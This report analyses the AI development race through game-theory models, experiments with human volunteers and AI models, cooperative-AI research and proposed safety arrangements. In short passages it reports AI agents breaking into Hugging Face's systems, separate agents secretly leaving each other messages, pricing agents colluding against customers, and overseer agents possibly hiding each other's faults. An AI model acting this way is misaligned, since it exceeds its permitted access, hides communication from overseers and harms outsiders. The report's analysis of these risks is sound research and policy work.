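- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't.

The theorem also covers a hazard that grows as capability gets further ahead of safety. In that case, λ is the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. The theorem applies to strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions, not on how they got there.

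If α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, the lower cutoff is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the upper cutoff is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

| Hazard | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.286 | Pacing |

The unit of time here is arbitrary. If the firms discount profits at 10% a year, then r = 3 makes one unit equal to 30 years, and the two cutoffs are about a 1.7% and a 3.3% chance of disaster a year. But α = 2 would then mean that a firm's own progress raises its profits by only about 7% a year, whereas Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in 2025. If profits respond more strongly to progress, both cutoffs rise in proportion, and the firms slow down only at a higher risk of disaster.

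### Why slowing down alone doesn't work

At a hazard of 0.7, both firms would be better off if both paced, and neither would have a reason to stop once they had started. Yet they can also get stuck racing. Suppose they are level and one decides to pace while the other continues to race. The racer becomes the more advanced firm, so both face the same hazard as before, and the firm that slowed down falls behind. With these numbers, the slower firm's profits stop growing, and its position is worth 1/(3 + 0.7) = 0.270 instead of the 0.370 it would get by racing.

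A firm that is ahead can do a little better, because its own slowdown keeps the frontier safe while it leads. But a rival that always races keeps reducing its profits. Even with a lead so large that the rival would never catch up, pacing would be worth only 1/(r + β − gα) = 0.333. The upper cutoff is therefore a hazard of 1. Above that, racing is worth less than 0.333, and a leader would rather slow down for a while even if it expected its rival never to do the same.

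Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard that grows over time and an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is at the safety threshold, slightly ahead of its rival. Its payoff is 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then both race, compared with 0.3448 if it races straight away. A profit-maximising firm would therefore refuse to pace, even though the loss is small.

The same slowdown would be worthwhile if the rival responded differently. In the pacing equilibrium, the firm behind races to catch up while the leader waits at the threshold, and then both pace. The firm behind doesn't slow down earlier, because the leader would have to wait longer and might decide not to wait at all. A leader that understands this can tolerate the rival's racing, as long as it expects the racing to stop when they draw level. So the firms are in something like the stag hunt, and they need a reason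 to expect the right response from each other.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which stopping is permanent and a firm can get its rival to stop by stopping first. Past a certain level of capability, a firm whose rival has stopped for good would rather stop too. If each firm can immediately see what the other does, and each knows the other is rational, the first to stop can count on the second to follow. As a result, neither goes past that level.

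Self-interest may not lead to restraint if firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh study a version of the model in which rational firms would always prefer to stop together, but each firm thinks the other might be a fanatic that will never stop. They find that too much suspicion makes disaster certain in every equilibrium. With moderate suspicion, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, and with very little, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, because each firm may then prefer to wait for the other to stop first.

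Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about unilateral restraint. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and a firm that can convincingly commit to going slower leads its rivals to slow down too. But making such a commitment convincing is hard, for the reasons given earlier, and the model doesn't include a rival determined to race whatever other firms do.

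### Why a low risk makes cooperation impossible

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, cooperation is hardest when the danger is small. At a hazard of 0.3, joint racing gives each firm a payoff of 0.435 and joint pacing gives only 0.400, so the firms don't want to cooperate on slowing down.

No promise or threat can change this. Starting from a tie, a firm can always race, and its rival can't go faster. The firm then faces the same hazard as if both were racing, and its profits are at least as high because a slower rival takes less business from it. It can therefore guarantee itself at least 0.435 whatever the rival does, so it has no reason to settle for 0.400. The rival could threaten to race forever if the firm ever stopped pacing. That threat works when both firms would be worse off racing, but here both prefer racing.

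Unlike developers in the prisoner's dilemma, who both want joint care but fail to get it, two firms in the low-hazard region would not slow down even with a better agreement or more trust. Only someone who can change their profits, such as a government or their customers, can make them slow down.

"Low" here means low compared with the profits from going faster. If firms discount at 10% a year, a hazard of 0.3 is a 1% chance of disaster every year, or about 26% over 30 years. If the firms race forever, a disaster is certain eventually. They accept this because distant profits are worth little to them, but the public might reasonably see it very differently.

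The lower cutoff depends on α − β, the firms' gain when both advance together. If AI companies mostly take customers from each other, that gain is small. With β = 1.9 instead of 1, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and pacing becomes possible at a much smaller hazard. But the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, stays at 1. The firms then have a lot to gain from an agreement but could still fail to reach one over a wide range of hazards.

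Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms that pace give up little growth when safety progresses quickly. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A hazard of 0.3, which allowed only racing before, is then high enough to make pacing an equilibrium and to stop permanent racing from being one. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows during a race, because patient firms care more about the greater danger later.

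Waiting too long has the reverse effect. If the firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause and live with the danger until safety research catches up. At a hazard of 0.7, they will pause only if the wait is shorter than about 0.07 units of time, or roughly two years at the same 10% discount rate. If the wait would be longer, both firms prefer to keep racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes only from building more advanced systems, so stopping removes it at once. The two papers therefore have different implications for a late pause, and which is right depends on whether today's systems stay dangerous while development is paused.

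Some company leaders say they would hold back if others did. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If they meant it, Google and Anthropic aren't in the low-hazard region. But such things are easy to say when nobody expects the condition to be met.

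### Would a country choose a moratorium?

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to countries. In their model, two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or to pause. If a state races and wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1 because extinction would be worse than being dominated.

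The state with more capability is more likely to win, and racing gives a state an advantage over a rival that pauses. How much these advantages matter depends on uncertainty about the technology, which Roussel and colleagues call σ. When σ is small, a slight advantage nearly decides the race.

If the states are evenly matched, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give two thresholds for C. Both states race below about 1.6, and both pause above about 8.9. Between the thresholds, each state does best by matching the other. At C = 3, for example, each gets 0.50 if both pause and −0.03 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets −0.19 and the other gets 0.33. This is a stag hunt, which fits Katzke and Futerman's view of the race.

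A smaller prize makes a moratorium easier. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If σ rises to 0.2 instead, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a less dependable advantage.

When one state is ahead, the leader may pause while the other races, an outcome that isn't emphasised in the firms' model. With a lead of 0.2, and again W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the state behind has a 12% chance of winning if both pause and a 38% chance if it races while the leader pauses. At C = 2 the leader would pause whatever its rival did, and the rival would race. An American government frightened enough to pause might therefore find that China, with the same view of the danger, had more reason to continue. China would join the pause only if C were above about 3.6.

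The middle region resembles the one in Fudenberg and Koh's theorem, but the low-risk regions differ. Two evenly matched states that race because C is low would both still prefer a joint pause, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. They lose nothing by pausing together, because in the equations one of them still wins safely and the delay doesn't reduce the value of winning. "Pausing" is therefore closer to developing very carefully than to a ban. Fudenberg and Koh's firms give up growth whenever they slow down, so they may not want to. A real moratorium would delay medical and economic benefits as well as military ones, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to what would be lost.

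Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see C as higher. They cite opinion polls, the safety institutes that several governments created after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and an open letter from the same year that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures. This is decent evidence that concern has spread, but weaker evidence that it would lead a government to give up an advantage. The present US administration's promise to remove barriers to winning doesn't suggest a high estimate of C. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

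The thresholds also depend on the 15% figure, which is the paper's estimate from surveys in which AI researchers disagreed widely. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, and gave a correspondingly smaller boost, the thresholds for evenly matched states would be about 2.9 and 5.2. States would then have to fear disaster more before self-interest could sustain a joint pause, but racing would also stop being stable at a lower level of fear. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that conditions for cooperation between countries could appear once a model of the race includes the cumulative risks of AI.

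### More than two developers

Most of these models have two players, but at least five American companies and several Chinese ones are building advanced AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the most advanced firm determines the danger for everyone. If this also holds with more firms, each firm depends on the restraint of every other firm able to reach the frontier. Seven of eight firms could hold back and gain no protection, because the eighth would push the frontier past the danger threshold.

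Fudenberg and Koh note that the reasoning in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more than two firms, so having more firms doesn't always rule out restraint. The first firm to stop knows that the others will see it stop, the second knows the same, and so on until the last firm prefers to stop. But each step depends on perfect observation and on every firm being rational, so with more firms there are more chances for a step to fail.

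Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a more fragmented industry devotes more of its resources to speed, even if its total resources stay fixed. Past a certain number of competitors, firms race even though each expects that reaching AGI will do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

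The same cutoff affects what governments should do about computing power and other resources. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when there are few firms, because firms spend part of them on safety, but more dangerous when there are many. Restricting computing power in an industry of two or three developers could therefore make the outcome worse. The authors see some merit in mergers and in a cautious public project, but mergers have drawbacks that the race model isn't meant to capture, including higher prices and more concentrated power.

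### When developers disagree about the danger

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard and where the safety threshold is. Real developers know neither, and they disagree. Suppose one company believes the hazard is 0.7 and another believes it is 0.3. The first would pace if the second did. The second expects 0.435 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, so it won't pace. When disagreement is strong enough to put two companies in different regions, the less worried one determines the outcome.

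Askell and colleagues also describe how a cautious company that knows its rival is less worried has less reason to expect cooperation and more to fear from the rival getting ahead. Its concern about the danger may therefore lead it to speed up. Evidence of danger that convinces both companies could do more for restraint than a new promise from either. Evidence that the danger is small would make restraint harder to achieve, but also less necessary.

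When nobody can measure the threshold, two companies that both intend to pace may disagree about how fast they can safely go. One could then mistake the other's honest judgement for cheating and go back to racing. Developers can also hide progress before they release a model, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when rivals take longer to see each other's progress.

### Who pays for safety and who bears the harm

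In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at the rate g without anyone devoting resources to it. In reality, developers do much of this research themselves, with staff and computing power that they could use to improve their models. If one company's discoveries make everyone safer, each company has some reason to leave the work to the others. Racing could then lower g, which would raise both cutoffs and make pacing harder to sustain. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms do have to give something up for safety, but they don't respond to one another over time as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's.

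If more money would speed up safety research, governments could make restraint more attractive by funding it. This wouldn't require developers to trust each other. It would work less well if the research needed access to the most advanced models, since someone would have to build those first.

The remaining assumption is that firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses a disaster would cause society. Courts might try to make them do so through damages. At a hazard of 0.3, damages would have to reach about 0.38 to make racing no better for a firm than pacing, which is nearly the firm's entire value under pacing (0.40). But the firm would have to pay just when it had lost all its future profits. Askell and colleagues note that a company will tend to give too little weight to catastrophes that would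 cost more than it could ever pay.

Charging firms before a disaster would avoid this. In the same example, an 8% levy on profits earned while the frontier was above the threshold would make racing worth 0.92 × 0.435 = 0.400, the same as pacing. A higher levy would make joint pacing the better choice for both firms, although they could still get stuck racing if each expected the other to. The authorities would also have to know when a developer had crossed the threshold, which is much harder than calculating the levy.

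Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support regulation not only out of public spirit but also because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. That makes sense for firms in the middle region, which lose money by racing but can't stop alone. A firm that believed the hazard was low would lose profits under the same limits and so would have reason to oppose them.

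## What do experiments with people and AI models show?

The previous section used game theory to work out what rational developers would do. Real people may be more trusting or more reckless. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on OpenAI and Anthropic, so researchers have had volunteers, and more recently AI models, act as companies in a simplified race.

### Volunteers in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers online and had each of them run a technology company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. Each round also paid them in experimental units worth two pence each, with A's earnings first here:

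| | B plays Safe | B plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| A plays Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so players couldn't plan for a final move. Races should last nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, and tied players split it.

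A winner, however, could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of ending up with nothing. Losers faced no such risk and kept what they had earned from the rounds.

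Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected more Safe play in the 90% group than in the 60% group, and they expected players' choices in an earlier gambling task to be related to how often they chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed, as players in the two groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and their gambling choices were barely related to how often they did so.

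The researchers added the 10% group later, and it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, but about 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. An analysis that accounted for nationality and for paired players' influence on each other found no clear effect of the risk level.

### Why a little carelessness paid so well

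The size of the prize may explain why the risk level mattered so little. A round paid at most 2.4 units, whereas finishing half a step ahead was enough to win 100. These are the average earnings that the rules imply for one player in a nine-round race:

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
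| Unsafe only once, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A player who chose Unsafe just once would win the whole prize if the rival didn't respond. Even in the 90% group, the chance of a setback would be only 10%, because the player had chosen Unsafe in just one of nine rounds. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% reduced the reward for this tactic by only four units, so the experiment may have compared two deterrents that were more similar than they appeared. Raising the maximum penalty for AI companies could have a similarly small effect if the penalty rose in proportion to how often a company cut corners and doing so once was enough to win.

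The rules also gave players who were far behind a reason to be careless. A player with no hope of winning earned 1.4 units more per round by playing Unsafe, whatever the rival did. Such a player also couldn't suffer a setback, whereas a real company in last place could still release a dangerous product.

### Following a rival's lead

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to match their rival's previous choice. Among players who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe (the regression coefficient was about 0.61, and e^0.61 ≈ 1.8). An increase of that size would turn a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe into about 65%.

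The researchers found this pattern by exploring their data, so it is more likely to be a fluke than one they had predicted. It was also weaker in the analysis they had planned in advance, which accounted for each pair of players' general tendency towards Unsafe play. In that analysis, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

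The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, those who were ahead chose Unsafe less often. But this difference was significant only if the analysis also included each player's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.11 without it). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so it's hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that produced it.

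If players do copy each other's carelessness, one company's visible shortcuts could spread through an industry. That would fit the stag hunt, where each developer acts on what it expects the other to do. But the players were volunteers who played for a few pounds and had no way to make an agreement. A setback in the game also hurt only the careless winner, whereas a real one can hurt another company, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

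### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same race, each against a copy of itself. Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote this paper, so it isn't an independent check on their experiment.

The models differed widely. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. People had averaged 56%, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

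They also responded differently to the risk of a setback. For five of the models, Pham and colleagues give Unsafe rates over whole races, which can be set beside the volunteers' rates from the second round on:

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
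| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most extreme, playing Unsafe on nearly every move at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its play at the lowest risk is not as bad as the label "Unsafe" suggests, because at a 10% maximum risk two players who always play Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always play Safe. GPT-5-nano's low rate of Unsafe moves isn't good evidence of careful judgement, because it hardly reacted to the risk.

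Players with similar averages could still behave differently. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while for GPT-5-nano the best predictor was who was ahead. When the researchers grouped the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, people's games covered all eleven, but every Claude Opus 5 game fell into one of two. Anyone who used AI models as cheap substitutes for human players would miss much of the variety in human play.

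It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension, but on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always gave the correct payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. A model can evidently produce sensible-looking moves without keeping track of the race. The newer models may do much better, but the researchers didn't ask them the same questions.

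The Qwen model was also sensitive to wording. Pham and colleagues replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the game through eight stories, without changing the rules. Six of the stories changed how the model played when P meant Safe, by as much as 34 percentage points compared with a plain version, but none did when Q meant Safe. A player who understood the game would have no reason to let these changes affect its play, and the model failed the comprehension test for this version too.

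Instructions had a large effect even on the newer models. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher, depending on the model, when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious. Among the human volunteers, measured appetite for risk had made almost no difference. The AI models were following instructions, so their response doesn't mean they have an appetite for risk of their own.

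Only two OpenAI models played races with three to five companies. GPT-5-nano's Unsafe rate was 16% with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. These results don't show whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous, as they do in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, because the payoffs also changed with the number of companies.

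### The field of cooperative AI

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can help people, institutions and other AI systems cooperate. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues argued in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that it should be a field of its own. They thought AI research had concentrated on making individual systems more intelligent and had neglected the ability of groups to solve problems together.

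They organise the field around understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrate each with self-driving cars. A car needs to understand what others know and want, such as whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has seen it. It also needs to communicate, perhaps to warn the cars behind it about debris. Commitment matters when a car is crossing several lanes and another driver would make room only if it won't stay in the gap. Institutions, such as a well-designed congestion charge, can leave all drivers better off.

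Dafoe and colleagues apply the same ideas to pandemics. Countries would benefit from sharing medical supplies, but in a crisis each is under great pressure to break its promises. AI developers could face similar pressure to abandon an agreement when one of them is close to a breakthrough.

The field covers AI agents that cooperate on someone's behalf and tools that help people cooperate, such as translation software and systems for group decisions. These tools could be useful to two rivals even if no AI agent made decisions for either of them.

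### Will AI agents cooperate when it costs them?

Dafoe and colleagues wanted more research on mixed motives, where the parties share some interests and conflict on others. Cobben and colleagues have since tested 15 AI models in such situations, using 1,535 short scenarios based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks. In one scenario, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

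Each model again played against itself. On average, the models achieved the best combined result for the two players in 61% of cases, but this depended heavily on the game and the model. In Chicken, one of the games in the table, two drivers head straight for each other, and the worst result comes if neither swerves.

| | Average of 15 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
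|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 98% | 59% | 18% | 2% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 70% | 31% | 85% | 20% |
| Chicken | 77% | 92% | 91% | 91% | 54% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved much as game theory predicts, usually cooperating in the stag hunt and seldom in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in almost every prisoner's dilemma but less reliably in the stag hunt. GPT-5.2's 31% cooperation rate in the stag hunt is discouraging, because there it had nothing to gain by exploiting its partner, a copy of itself, and only needed that copy to cooperate too.

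Results were about six points lower when different models played each other, and the most cooperative models accounted for most of the drop. A company might therefore hesitate to use a cooperative agent if it didn't know what kind of agent its rival was using.

Presentation also affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken stories, the models reached the best joint result about 11 percentage points less often. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, the models defected in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Some of the cooperation in the original scenarios may therefore have come less from the payoffs than from the moral associations of a story about weapons or medicine.

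GPT-5.1, one of the 15 models tested, wrote and screened the scenarios. Two human annotators checked 30 of them and mostly agreed about which game each represented. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to how the latest models would behave.

### Arrangements that make cooperation pay

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that six recent models consistently defected in one-off social dilemmas, games in which individual incentives work against the common good. This fits the result for prisoner's dilemmas presented without a story. The researchers then tried four changes to the games: letting the same players meet repeatedly, showing players their partners' past behaviour, offering a mediator who could act for them, and letting them sign contracts that moved money between them.

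The last two are easiest to see in their prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

Suppose a mediator offers to choose for any player who accepts. It announces that it will cooperate if both players accept and defect if only one does. If B accepts, A gets 2 by accepting too, but only 1 by staying out and defecting, because the mediator then defects for B. Accepting is also safe for A if B stays out, because the mediator then defects for A.

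A contract could instead require anyone who defects alone to pay the other player 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator would then earn 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. The player who cooperated would also get 1.5 instead of nothing, so trusting the other side would be less risky.

Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts and mediation worked best for getting players to cooperate. Repetition helped much less once players kept changing partners. They also simulated a population in which strategies that earned more became more common. This selection usually favours defection in a one-off dilemma, but under these arrangements it made cooperation more frequent. The result is hopeful for competitive industries because it doesn't depend on the players being generous. Most of the models explained their choices at least partly in terms of their own interests.

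Cobben and colleagues also found that a mediator helped most, raising the share of best joint results from 62% to 93% among the six models they tried it on. Contracts added only three percentage points. In Chicken, contracts increased crashes from 6% to 38%, because models often drove straight on when told the other driver would swerve.

The two studies' findings on contracts probably differ because the word means something different in each. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, a contract changes the payoff of each choice. Cobben and colleagues only described a binding agreement about the players' actions in the prompt, and the model could ignore it. Their mediator was also just a passage in the prompt, which recommended an action to each player. Some of the improvement may only reflect a tendency of AI models to follow advice from a source described as trustworthy.

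In both experiments, the players also have a reliable mediator or an enforced contract, which AI developers lack. OpenAI and Anthropic would first have to create an equivalent, and each would need to believe that it would still work when breaking the agreement became profitable.

### Agents that cooperate can also collude

Cooperation between AI agents can be bad for everyone else. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to. In other work it cites, AI agents divided markets among themselves. The agents benefited from cooperating, but their customers would have paid higher prices.

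Dafoe and colleagues warned from the start that a group can use its skill at cooperating to shut others out, and that some of the abilities involved are also useful for coercion. An AI that can identify what a rival fears could help to reassure that rival or to threaten it.

The danger also applies to using AI for oversight. A developer that has one AI agent inspect another's work would want the agents to cooperate in finding faults, never in hiding them. The developer couldn't predict which they would do from high scores in a prisoner's dilemma, because the game has no outsiders for the players to harm.

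### Would cooperative AI make developers cooperate?

Experiments provide good evidence that AI agents can cooperate with one another, at least in simple games with suitable payoffs. How often they cooperate depends heavily on the model, the wording and the rules, so the experiments give no single rate.

AI tools could plausibly also help people negotiate or monitor an agreement, which was one of Dafoe and colleagues' original hopes. The game experiments don't test this because they use AI models only as players, not as advisers or inspectors. A better test would give an AI assistant to some human negotiators but not others, then compare how good their agreements were and how long they lasted.

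The claim that developers will cooperate because their AI systems can do so is much weaker. A company decides what its agents are for, and Pham and colleagues could make cautious models reckless by changing the description of an executive. A developer determined to win could presumably do the same. Letting AI agents make more of a company's decisions wouldn't prevent this, because the company would still write their instructions.

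Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition favours cooperation only under certain conditions, even though customers and regulators may reject AI systems that don't cooperate. The parties have to meet repeatedly and recognise each other, reputation and punishment have to work, and all this has to happen before the damage is done. The researchers doubt that AI systems in use meet these conditions, since their dealings are often anonymous and their makers can retrain them.

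The developers themselves come closer. OpenAI and Anthropic know each other well and will be rivals for years, so each has a reputation to protect and chances to retaliate. But retaliation would come too late if the first serious breach of an agreement led to a disaster.

Better tools would also do little to help companies that don't want an agreement, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the danger is low.

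## What arrangements have been proposed?

Proposals for cooperation among AI developers range from swapping accident reports to moving the most advanced research into a single laboratory. They differ mainly in how much independence each company would give up. The table starts with the least demanding.

| Arrangement | A developer gives | A developer gets | Trigger | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
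| Sharing safety findings | Reports of accidents and useful methods | Its rivals' reports | A new finding or accident | Only the threat to stop sharing |
| Common standards | The freedom to do less than the standard | Rivals that bear the same costs | A model reaching an agreed level | An industry body or a regulator |
| Coordinated pausing | Time | Its rivals' time | Any member's model failing a danger test | A contract, a shared auditor or a law |
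| Promise to stop and assist | Its own project | A say in a careful rival's project | That rival coming close to AGI | Its own board, perhaps state officials |
| Joint laboratory | Staff, computing power and perhaps the right to work alone | A share of the results | None, because the laboratory is permanent | The governments behind it |
| Treaty | The right to decide for itself | Limits on foreign rivals too | A legal limit, for example on computing power | Its own government, with others watching |

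### Sharing findings and testing each other's models

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several things rival developers could do together without merging or slowing down. They could report accidents and near misses to each other, exchange methods for controlling models, or pool computing power for safety tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but few details of how it works are public.

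Such reports could be valuable. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's commitments as a charity, recounts that OpenAI staff noticed in May 2026 that supposedly separate AI agents were leaving each other messages. Two months later, agents broke into Hugging Face. An early warning might have led other developers, such as Anthropic and Meta, whose models also got into outside organisations' systems, to check their own testing environments. But companies can only report dangers they recognise, and OpenAI's staff didn't understand the significance of what they had seen.

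A company may also prefer not to share safety information. Reporting an accident can bring lawsuits and bad publicity, and rivals can use the company's safety methods without sharing their own. If they do, the company's only remedy is to stop sharing, which leaves everyone worse informed.

Developers could go further and test each other's models. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to do this. Each would get access to the other's commercial models, look for vulnerabilities and keep none of the other's data. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the deal had fallen through after reaching the contracts stage.

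A rival makes a good tester because it has the expertise to find faults and no reason to overlook them. But the reported deal covered only models already on sale, so it would not address risks that arise before release. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. Felstead raises the same concern about a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models.

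### Common standards

Companies that share information can still ignore what they learn. Under a common standard, every participating developer would have to meet the same requirements before it trained or released a more capable model. A careful company would then have less reason to worry that a competitor could overtake it by taking less care.

In an essay on 30 November 2026, which the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises, OpenAI called for limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. Developers could relax these limits as safety techniques improved. They would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable rules, and that pausing its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

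The thresholds need a measure of capability, and OpenAI thinks the most promising one is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10, and a better model would have a lower score. Perplexity is easy to calculate and fairly objective. But developers also improve models in ways that may not lower perplexity, such as rewarding them for solving problems or giving them better tools. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without its perplexity falling far enough to reach the next threshold.

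Even with a good measure, a standard that needs every developer's agreement will probably be weak enough for the least careful of them to accept. Large companies might also favour paperwork requirements that they can afford and a small competitor can't. A regulator could set a stricter standard and punish violations, which a voluntary body would find harder.

### What nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island

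Askell and colleagues suggest the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a model for AI. American nuclear operators have cooperated on safety through the institute for decades. They founded it in 1979, after a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March damaged public confidence in the whole industry.

Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the institute. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years to observe people at work and grade the plant. The reports are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

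The institute has sometimes failed to get results without the government regulator's backing. For years it criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the management didn't change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

AI developers have some of the same reasons to cooperate as nuclear plant operators. There are only a few developers, they expect to deal with each other for years, and a disaster at one company would probably bring suspicion and new rules on all the others. A bad enough accident could push them to cooperate, as Three Mile Island pushed nuclear plant operators, but it would be better to start before one happens.

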